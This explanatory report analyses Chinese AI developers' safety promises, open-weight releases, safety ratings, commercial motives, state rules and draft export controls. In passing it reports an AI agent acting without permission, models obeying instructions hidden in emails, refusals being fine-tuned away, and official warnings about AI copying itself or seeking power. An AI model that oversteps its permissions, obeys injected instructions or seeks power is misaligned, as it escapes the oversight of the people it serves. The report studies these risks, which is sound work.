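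| MiniMax | AIIA | The AIIA promises | Had not, by October 2026, published cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests together for a leading model | Who tests its models, and for what |
| Tencent | AIIA | The AIIA promises | Removed cyber functions from Hy4 and hired outside testers | Whether the tests led to the removal |

Signing doesn't seem to predict disclosure. Moonshot wasn't among the first signatories of either text, yet it included safety tests in its K2 report. Alibaba signed in December 2024 but left such tests out of its Qwen3 report five months later. Seven of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count had signed (ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). Safety results were missing for the great majority of the releases counted, but the count goes back to 2021, so some of those releases came before the promise.

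Zhipu's missing framework is the clearest broken promise in the table. The Future of Life Institute found none in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the Seoul deadline. Zhipu agreed to that date, and a framework is most useful if a company writes it before it has a dangerous model. Both points would weaken the defence Zhipu could offer, that it had no frontier model and so nothing to write a framework about.

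Zhipu may have done better on testing. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that Zhipu has publicly said it uses NetEase, a Chinese internet company, for dangerous-capability assessments before deployment. If so, Zhipu kept its promise to test but neglected the part of its promise that outsiders can see. This makes it less likely that Zhipu is indifferent to the risk, although nobody can judge how good the assessments were without the results.

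### Does publishing weights break a promise?

Publishing weights doesn't in itself break the December 2024 commitments, since companies that promised safety measures for open-source models clearly expected to keep releasing them. Zhipu would break the Seoul commitments by publishing a frontier model that exceeded the company's own risk threshold and that it couldn't make safe. Zhipu hasn't published any thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether it has done this.

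The Seoul signatories also promised to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards would reduce it. It is highly foreseeable that someone will download an open-weight model and fine-tune away its refusals. To apply the promise seriously to such a release, a company would have to test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Zhipu hasn't reported such a test for GLM-5.3.

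A stronger complaint concerns the promise to inform the public of potential risks. The AIIA signatories can do this through a service agreement, but people who download weights from Hugging Face never accept the agreement for the hosted service. Model documentation is the obvious place to warn them, and the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 didn't mention safety evaluations. However, DeepSeek promised to describe risks, not to publish test results, and its transparency page lists some risks in general terms. That may satisfy the commitment, which is worded so loosely that almost any disclosure would count.

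Western signatories have also fallen short. Mistral agreed to the Seoul commitments but, like Zhipu, had published no safety framework by June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that all four had since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced binding company commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, and made a pause something the company would consider in light of its competitors' actions.

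The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so Anthropic may have kept to the wording. But the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Zhipu failed in a different way from Anthropic, which visibly weakened a detailed promise. Zhipu never published the details that would let anyone see a change.

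### What the ratings measure

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts graded against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
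|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed "Risk assessment", which includes dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing before release, and trials of whether a model helps people cause real harm. Zhipu and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI on "Current harms", which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents. One would expect roughly this pattern from companies that work on the harms regulators ask about, but also from companies that test for catastrophic risk and don't publish the results, because the experts relied mainly on public information.

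Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. Zhipu did, and the index gives credit for answering and for endorsing the institute's own statement on superintelligence. Any advantage this gave Zhipu can't have been large, since Zhipu and Alibaba both received a D for information sharing and finished a hundredth of a point apart. The institute also gave its seven experts an explanation of Chinese rules, and one of them, Yi Zeng, runs a safety institute in Beijing.

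A bigger problem is that the evidence ends in early June 2026, before the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's December policy. The institute chose its companies before DeepSeek released V4, and it didn't grade Moonshot, MiniMax or Tencent. The ratings are good evidence that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed far less than the leading American companies up to that point, but they don't cover changes later in the year.

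### What leaders have said

Zhipu's leaders have been unusually willing to talk about extreme risk. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute reports that Zhang and the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

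In June 2026, Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Claude Mythos before the end of the year, as ChinaTalk reported. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview out of general release because it considered the model too dangerous, so Tang was forecasting that China would soon reach that level. Zhang could still have been sincere in signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25% and continues to build frontier models. But signing required little of Zhipu, because a general prohibition would bind the company only if it bound its rivals too. The American companies that endorsed the option of a pause in 2026 attached much the same condition.

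Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, was more specific. According to the journalists Ding and Anderson, he said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". He placed the danger in the future, as the below-threshold explanation would predict, although the British and American tests suggest some Chinese models had already reached the cyber threshold by that summer. Tencent's conduct matched his words, since it had reduced Hy4's cyber functions before release. But China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks the month before, so either Yao's concern or a wish to satisfy officials would have led to the same decision.

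Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public, and little is known of his views apart from some remarks to investors. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report from January 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. His silence is therefore not evidence that he dismisses catastrophic risk or that he privately worries about it. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference in late 2025 that AI would eventually free people from work altogether and that this would profoundly disrupt society. That is a serious concern, but a different one from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

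Alibaba's leaders also rarely discuss extreme risk in public, but their public statements are a poor guide to the company's safety work. The index's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about how prone its models are to misaligned behaviour, and thought it had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

The most openly dismissive leader in the index is Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who said in February 2026 that warnings about extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". None of the statements from Zhipu, Tencent or DeepSeek is nearly as dismissive. If the sceptical prediction means that Chinese company leaders reject the idea of catastrophic risk, their public statements don't support it. They give more support to the weaker claim that leaders may believe the risk is real while their companies do little about it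 until officials ask.

### Safety as compliance

That weaker claim is close to Graylin's finding from the 2026 World AI Conference that laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance. Graylin and colleagues report that contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information, and that chemical, biological and similar misuse got little attention. Chinese laboratories also tend to define artificial general intelligence as a system smart enough to do human work. A developer who thinks of advanced AI this way has less reason to imagine it escaping control.

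Before launching a chatbot to the public, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to ChinaTalk, the filing includes a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Companies also test their models on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that they refuse what they should without refusing too much else. Vendors on Taobao, an online marketplace, offered to prepare the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). But regulators barely reacted when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of catastrophic misuse, so compliance alone gave companies little reason to run such tests.

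The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view from public documents. It attributed the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. It also quoted a reviewer who called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote part of the same account, was more hopeful. He described a growing network of Chinese institutions that work on frontier risks, and he called Xi Jinping's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing companies and Triolo was mostly describing institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Triolo considers perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country, builds models that compete with those it might test. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can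 legally demand access to a company's model before release.

Several of the developers' actions are hard to explain as compliance alone. The internet regulator's rules rarely cover dangerous capabilities, yet Zhipu says it pays NetEase to assess them. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's tests of V4 Pro, and Moonshot published jailbreak results for K2 without having signed either set of commitments. Informal pressure from officials may have prompted some of these steps, and DeepSeek commissioned its tests late in a year when Beijing was taking more interest in catastrophic risks. Zhipu's statement about NetEase is the best evidence that at least one developer looked for these risks before the state took much interest in them.

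## Weighing the commercial reasons for releasing weights

Chinese developers gain in several ways from publishing their models' weights, even though leading models are expensive to train and publishing the weights gives them to rivals for free. The most detailed account of their reasoning comes from Liang Wenfeng, who explained DeepSeek's strategy to investors in a four-hour online meeting. A text of the meeting, dated 20 May 2026, leaked in July.

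Huxiu (2026), in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”*, published the text with a warning that speech-recognition software produced it, an AI system tidied it up, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The text doesn't show who is speaking. However, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the text is broadly genuine.

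### How a free model pays

Foreign companies that don't want to send their data to a Chinese server can run a Chinese model on their own machines. Stanford HAI says this greatly reduces the risk that Chinese authorities or competitors will see the data, and that American companies, from startups to large technology groups, have widely adopted Chinese models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, but the figures do show that publishing weights leads to adoption.

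A business can run DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models in its own data centre without paying DeepSeek, as ChinaTalk points out, so adoption only brings in money if the developer has something else to sell. Alibaba has the most obvious product, because it is China's leading cloud provider. It markets Qwen as an "AI operating system" for businesses and names HP and AstraZeneca as clients. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Stanford HAI expects that such decisions may bring Alibaba's cloud more customers from across Southeast Asia.

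DeepSeek has no cloud business, so it sells access through its API, mostly to companies. In February 2025 it published an estimate of R1's theoretical revenue of $562,027 on an average day, with a profit of 545% over costs, but said its actual revenue was substantially lower. By May 2026 Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*.

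Open releases also give a little-known laboratory a reputation. Stanford HAI says that researchers at these companies see them as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, which matters when they choose an employer. Liang told the investors that sharing gives his staff a sense of achievement and holds them together. According to Huxiu, a stable team is the one interest he won't give up, and DeepSeek loses far fewer people than its rivals. Investors noticed the company's reputation too. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* puts DeepSeek's valuation in its first outside funding round at roughly $52 billion, which is very high for a company with that level of sales.

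Outside engineers improve the models at no cost to the developer. CAISI has observed that their modifications often benefit the original developer and make its models harder to displace. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on other developers' models, Qwen and Llama, and Chinese local governments that installed DeepSeek's own models reportedly sent feedback to its engineers. In AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Tiezhen Wang, who used to work with Asian developers at Hugging Face, describes open source as a way of coordinating research.

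Publishing weights also pushes down rivals' prices, because any cloud company can offer the model and compete on price. DonanımHaber's *Amerikalıları zora sokabilir* argues that Chinese open models limit what Western companies can earn. Liang expects only three or four Chinese developers to survive, with few differences between them except time and cost. A company that believes it has the lowest costs has good reason to want such a market.

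### Scarce chips and low prices

Chip shortages could be another reason to publish weights. Chips used to serve customers aren't available for training, and DeepSeek is short of them. In the leaked remarks, Liang put its computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what leading American companies have. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

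If DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, customers and cloud companies can run the model on their own chips. That must have helped DeepSeek in early 2025, when its user numbers rose sharply after R1. But Liang's figures concern training, and his pricing makes it doubtful that DeepSeek still wants others to take over much of the work of running its models.

Liang sets API prices so that DeepSeek recovers the cost of its hardware in ten months. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, calls this a "6x pricing rule", presumably because a machine that pays for itself in ten months earns six times its cost over five years. According to Huxiu's summary, other companies can't profit from hosting DeepSeek's models at these prices, because Liang believes Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times higher. If a rival's costs were four times DeepSeek's, it would need 40 months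 at the same price to recover the cost of its machines, longer than the three years over which many companies write them off.

So DeepSeek can publish its weights without losing many API customers to other hosts. If it mainly wanted those hosts to handle the demand for its models, it would charge more so that they could make a profit.

Liang described his low prices as restraint. He said demand barely responds to price, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. But the published weights limit how much he could raise prices. At double the price, the rival in the example would recover its costs in 20 months instead of 40, and hosting DeepSeek's models would start to look attractive. Competition would therefore force some of this restraint on him anyway.

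### Do laggards open and leaders close?

If money drives these decisions, a company should publish when the new business it attracts is worth more than the sales it loses. In symbols, it publishes when

aN > sR

where N is the number of users the weights attract, a is the average profit the company eventually makes from each, R is the profit it would make by selling the model only through its own service, and s is the share of R it loses to people who run the weights elsewhere. A company with a mediocre model and few customers has a small R, so publishing costs it little. A company with an excellent model or a huge audience has more to lose. Laggards should therefore open their models and leaders should close them.

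Baidu is the best test because it changed its policy. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025, five months after R1, the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes the reversal to competition from successful open models with permissive licences. Once customers could get comparable models for free, Baidu had less to gain from keeping its own models closed.

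Baidu opened a newer model after keeping older ones closed. A company that kept weights closed because of catastrophic risk would become more reluctant to publish them as its models improved, so fear of misuse evidently wasn't why Baidu had kept the older ones closed. This doesn't show that Baidu dismissed the risk, since it may have judged all of these models harmless.

ByteDance already has hundreds of millions of chatbot users, so it has little need to publish weights to attract more. It keeps its main models closed, as the commercial explanation predicts. Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* quotes Liang as saying he sees no benefit at all to ByteDance in a closed model. Both companies may be right about their own business, since DeepSeek sells cheap access to developers and ByteDance has a mass audience to protect. But ByteDance counts as a leader only by the size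 of its audience, because it isn't ahead of the American developers in capability.

Alibaba releases the weights of smaller models to bring developers to its cloud, and sells access to the larger Qwen 4 only through its API. It may also have had a safety motive for withholding Qwen 4's weights, but the commercial motive would have been sufficient on its own.

Licences have followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024, then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence a month later, when it was trying to win users around the world. Moonshot tightened its terms in 2026 by adding conditions to the licence for Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese open model. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* notes that K3 also cost more to use than earlier Chinese open models. Moonshot still published the weights, but it had begun to use its lead to charge more.

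The commercial explanation also fits behaviour outside China. OpenAI kept its best models closed and in August 2025 released the weights of weaker ones, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier.

DeepSeek's openness is harder to explain by commercial motives alone. Liang told investors that even its strongest models would probably stay open, which a company interested only in profit wouldn't promise before knowing how valuable they would be. His commercial reasons included his belief that the AI market is too large for anyone to monopolise and that a company which tries will fail. But he put DeepSeek's vision first, saying that the company had wanted openness from the start, whereas Zhipu's openness had "a forced feeling".

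People pitching to investors usually stress profit, so the emphasis on vision is somewhat more believable than it would be in an advertisement. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk heard similar things from researchers when she toured several Chinese laboratories, including that openness is "in our blood" and that they want to repay what they learned from open-source software. Her colleague Aqib Zakaria suspects that some companies would rather close their models. Both could be true of the same company if its researchers and its finance department want different things.

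This belief in openness falls outside the five explanations and is compatible with almost any view of catastrophic risk. Someone can publish weights on principle because they think openness makes the world safer, or because they have never thought about the danger. Liang's promise was also easy to make in May 2026, when DeepSeek trailed the American leaders. DeepSeek's December policy now allows it to keep a risky model's weights private.

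Revenue figures don't show whether releasing weights reduces a company's income. 80,000 Hours says it is very hard to make money from open models, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But these companies also have weaker models, fewer chips and lower prices, which could explain some of the gap. Nobody has measured what they would earn if they closed the same models. A company half a year behind the frontier might well earn less by doing so.

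### Why the safety results are missing

Commercial reasons explain well why developers release weights, but the missing safety results must have another explanation, because a developer can publish both together. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss while competing for the same users as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Cost partly explains why the most demanding tests are missing. Liang told investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much high-quality data labelling as American companies, and that half of its core researchers were already working on labelling. A trial of whether a model helps people make a pathogen also needs experts, who are expensive in China too. But cheap tests are missing as often as expensive ones. Cisco's test of R1 cost less than $50, while DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), 40% of it from Liang.

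DeepSeek's researchers also had time to spare. ChinaTalk reports that they rarely work overtime and that managers try to leave half their time free for projects they choose themselves. A few of them could have run a basic safety evaluation in that time. If nobody did, neither management nor staff can have thought it very important. Publishing the results of any evaluation they did run would have taken almost no effort.

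The rush to launch doesn't explain much of the lack of safety results either. A company in a hurry can release a model first and document it later, as Chinese developers often do. According to Stanford HAI, the technical reports for R1, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came out between two days and two and a half weeks after the models. Kimi K2's report took the longest and was the only one with a section on safety evaluations. A rush can explain why safety results are late, but DeepSeek had months to add some to V3.2's documentation.

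Lack of demand is a better explanation. According to Stanford HAI, people seem to choose models based on usage costs, whether the models run on existing equipment, and how well they perform particular tasks. Customers care about some kinds of safety, such as whether a model leaks their data or obeys instructions hidden in an email, because they would suffer the damage themselves. A biological attack would mostly hurt other people, so a customer choosing a model to summarise contracts has no reason to ask how well it understands pathogens or to pay more for one whose developer has checked.

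Regulators weren't asking about catastrophic risk either. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Chinese rules until 2026 mainly covered public online services inside the country, and companies regarded weights posted on international sites as research tools and a way to catch up with the Americans. Investors don't seem to have asked about the risk. ChinaTalk found that the dangers of artificial general intelligence, which DeepSeek says it aims to build, never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting.

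We can learn more about Liang from that silence than from a missing section in a model card. He spoke at length about DeepSeek's goodwill towards the world and about AI systems that help to build their successors, a prospect that worries many researchers because it could lead to loss of control. He had an obvious opportunity to mention the risk. But he may have avoided it because he was trying to raise money from his listeners, and investors don't like hearing that a product could cause a catastrophe.

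Lack of demand removes the commercial reason to publish safety results, but a developer that cared about catastrophic risk would have its own reason to publish them. Lack of demand doesn't explain why that reason wasn't strong enough to produce a table of test scores. For rich companies such as Alibaba, and for DeepSeek after its funding round, the most plausible explanation is mild indifference. They don't necessarily reject the risk, but they give it little attention when nobody outside the company asks them to.

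Commercial incentives can also discourage a company from testing its models for dangerous capabilities. The tests bring in no revenue, and a bad result might oblige the company to delay a release or explain itself to officials. If it never runs them, it can continue to say in good faith that it knows of no danger.

### Publishing a model known to be dangerous

A wish to make money is compatible with real concern about catastrophic risk. Drug companies want profits and also don't want to poison their customers. What matters is how much profit a developer would give up to avoid harm, and the rule above can include this. Let H be the expected harm that publication adds, in money, and let λ be the weight the developer gives to a dollar of harm to others. It publishes when

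aN − sR > λH

A completely indifferent company has a λ of zero, and one that treats other people's losses as its own has a λ of one.

Suppose a developer expects to gain $20 million by publishing, and believes there is a 1% chance that its model will cause $10 billion of damage that wouldn't otherwise happen. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer publishes anyway, it values a dollar of harm to others at less than 20 cents. It may still care somewhat about that harm, but if the damage happens, it will be just as bad as if the developer didn't care at all.

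The added harm is hard to estimate. A developer should leave out damage that attackers could do with models they already have, and subtract attacks that defenders prevent by using the new model. A company could know that its model is good at hacking and honestly believe that publishing it adds almost nothing to the danger, in which case publishing would be little evidence of the company's values.

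Kimi K3 comes closest to a real case, because Moonshot published its weights four days after the British and American governments reported on its hacking ability. Moonshot may have thought the release would help attackers little, since other open models could already find and exploit flaws. But K3 got further through AISI's simulated network than GLM-5.2, so releasing it probably added some danger.

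Moonshot could also have delayed the release, which would have been cheaper than keeping the weights private for good. It was already selling access to K3 through its hosted service, and the main downside of a delay would have been the embarrassment of missing an announced date. Suppose two more weeks of work on safeguards would have cost $1 million and removed a tenth of the $100 million of expected harm in the example. A company that refused to do that work would value a dollar of harm at less than 10 cents. Refusing a cheap precaution can therefore reveal more than refusing an expensive one. Zhipu accepted a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 the following month, so even a startup could bear such a delay commercially.

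The same reasoning applies to companies that withhold their weights. If aN is smaller than sR, a company will keep its best model closed even with a λ of zero, and ByteDance is probably in that position. DeepSeek's position is less clear. Inc. Russia notes that closing its strongest models could make business customers more dependent on its hosted service, but those that must keep data in-house could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always enforce their own safety rules when those rules conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's prices already protect it from most other hosts, and its reputation depends on openness. It would probably lose more than ByteDance by keeping a model closed, so doing so would be better evidence of concern about the risk.

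## Weighing Chinese state policy and rivalry with the United States

Chinese developers weigh these commercial gains and losses under a government that vets their chatbots and praises them for sharing their models. Since October 2026, it has also proposed limits on what they may send abroad. Official influence over a release makes it weaker evidence of the company's own attitudes.

### What a company must test before launch

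China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration.

In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out what the assessment should cover. The 31 risks it lists fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.

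Most of the testing concerns content because the regulator's main job is to control what people see online. The duty to file also depends on how much influence a service has over the public. A model that could help a dozen specialists alter a virus is much less the regulator's concern than a chatbot that repeats a banned slogan to millions of people.

In the same document, TC260 did tell companies to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for people using models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test questions or pass mark to this advice. Still, any developer that prepared a filing after February 2024 had an official text that named these risks, so it can't plausibly claim that nobody in China had raised them.

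Publishing weights abroad mostly falls outside these rules. The Interim Measures exclude developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, and posting a file on Hugging Face isn't normally such a service. DeepSeek has to file its Chinese chatbot with regulators, but it doesn't need separate approval to publish the weights behind it. The state therefore checks the chatbot, whose filters DeepSeek can still change, rather than the published weights.

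SemiAnalysis concludes that a laboratory can obey every Chinese rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. That seems right for the rules in force before October 2026, so any laboratory that ran one under those rules did so voluntarily, at least formally.

### How the state encouraged openness

The Chinese government supported open source before the companies that now depend on it existed. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, traces the slogan "open-source and openness" to a 2017 State Council policy document. In it, the council argued that engineers who shared their code and tools would help China's AI industry grow quickly, and called for technology to move both ways between civilians and the military.

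The State Council, China's cabinet, went further in August 2025 with its AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and academics' records. A young researcher can therefore benefit from an open release even if the employer earns nothing from it.

Competition from DeepSeek explains the timing of companies' turn to open weights better than state policy does. Companies did not change course soon after the policy changed. Baidu, for example, turned to open weights eight years after the 2017 document and two months before the AI+ plan. Officials then promoted a practice that was already working. Their support may still explain why companies kept publishing weights as their models grew stronger.

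Xi Jinping personally endorsed open source at the World AI Conference in July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about whom he was addressing. Lily Ottinger thought he might be reassuring Chinese researchers that the government was on their side, because they remembered its crackdown on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder. Aqib Zakaria took it as a warning to companies that wanted to close their models. If Zakaria is right, companies released at least some of the open models after July to comply with the government.

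The speech also touched on safety. Triolo called that reference groundbreaking, whereas Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk heard only a little more about safety than in earlier official statements. Zakaria thinks the speech combined openness with safety because Chinese leaders see AI as a normal technology, much like the internet, that should be spread as widely as possible and accompanied by good cybersecurity. A developer who shares that view could publish a strong model and still care about harm, because they expect defenders to cope.

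This view is easier to hold while the models are manageable. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that Kimi K3 was still weaker than Claude Mythos and suggested the speech might be a high point in rhetoric about openness. He compared it with Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as open for business only weeks before Beijing began an economic pressure campaign against South Korea.

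The rhetoric in favour of open source has continued so far. It was the theme of the World Internet Conference, held in Wuzhen from 2 to 5 November 2026 and co-hosted by the Cyberspace Administration, which handles companies' filings. Premier Li Qiang argued in his keynote that open source would help countries share the benefits of AI, and ministers from 20 countries agreed to cooperate more closely on open source. Colville reports that the chairman of OSChina, a large community of software developers, described open source as an expression of traditional Chinese culture. Colville worries that such claims will make the industry defensive about real safety problems.

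A DeepSeek researcher on a panel at Wuzhen was less defensive. He acknowledged that open source could amplify AI's safety problems and said the company was exploring limits on some of its models' capabilities, but added that closed models carry risks too. His remarks were more direct than anything on DeepSeek's transparency page, although by then officials were openly worried about the same thing.

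### Warnings without legal force

In September 2025, TC260 and other state bodies issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warned that flaws in an open base model can spread to products built on it, and that open models are easier for criminals to turn into malicious ones. It also warned that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, for example if those systems copied themselves or sought power. Neither this version nor version 3.0, which followed in September 2026, binds companies.

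Version 2.0 provides a small test of how closely developers follow official signals. DeepSeek released V3.2 less than three months later and didn't mention safety evaluations in its documentation. If companies acted on every official concern, the documentation would probably have included at least a paragraph about misuse. A non-binding warning evidently wasn't enough to prompt one, perhaps because the officials DeepSeek dealt with didn't ask about it.

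In early November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planner, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Ding and Anderson report that an official there said the country intended to build security measures into the development process. The Ministry of Commerce had already proposed a more forceful measure by then.

### The draft export restrictions

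On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are restrictions, which require a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI technologies whose export China would ban or restrict. One ban would cover AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Other bans would cover AI agents for highly sensitive settings and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category. AI that helps people find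 software flaws would need a licence if it exceeded set benchmarks.

A model's core technology, including its weights and source code, would also need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. But both law firms treat training data as a separate ground for control, so a large model could need a licence whatever it was trained on.

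At present the condition on training is the least restrictive. Epoch AI's estimates put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, so they favour a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a large model works on each piece of text. A common approximation shows the effect:

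C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters active at once, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, 95 billion are active at once. To reach 10²⁶ operations with that model, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as it used for Qwen3. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, seven trillion tokens would be enough.

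The size condition therefore affects more models. By 20 October, four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Zhipu had none that large, though ChinaTalk expected their next models to exceed the threshold. A developer could also deliberately keep a model just below it.

The ranking condition is the vaguest. The draft names no ranking body, and the condition covers general performance, specialised abilities, usage, training efficiency and safety. A model could need a licence because it was popular or unusually safe, which would make the condition poorly suited to finding the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

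### How the draft treats published weights

The ministry answered questions about the draft on the day it came out, and ITHome reprinted them in full. The answers show that what happens to a restricted model depends heavily on how foreigners get it.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
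| On the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| As newly published weights | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence would let companies export almost as soon as they filed a declaration. So the draft wouldn't prevent a company from publishing a world-leading model's weights, and headlines about China closing its models were exaggerated. The ministry lists support for open source among its reasons for the AI rules. But Akin notes that the ministry hasn't released all the details of these easier procedures, and officials could still attach conditions to them.

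In part of the table, the transfer that poses less catastrophic risk faces the stricter requirement. A Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to a known hospital in Singapore, but could get an automatic licence to release the same weights to everyone, including people it could not identify. This makes sense if the state wants to protect technology that companies could sell while keeping the benefits of open source, but makes little sense if it mainly fears what strangers will do with the model.

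Another problem is that the exemption for public technology seems to cover even banned exports, since Akin says it applies to every AI entry. A tool that writes malicious code would be a prohibited export until someone published it, and then it would be exempt. The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published file, but it also gives companies a reason to publish before the rules take effect, as ChinaTalk points out. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, during the consultation.

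General-purpose models are hard to classify too. Kimi K3 can write attack code, but Moonshot also sells it for ordinary programming. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that the category may depend on whether a system is built specially or mainly for a sensitive use. That would probably leave most chatbots outside the ban, regardless of their hacking ability.

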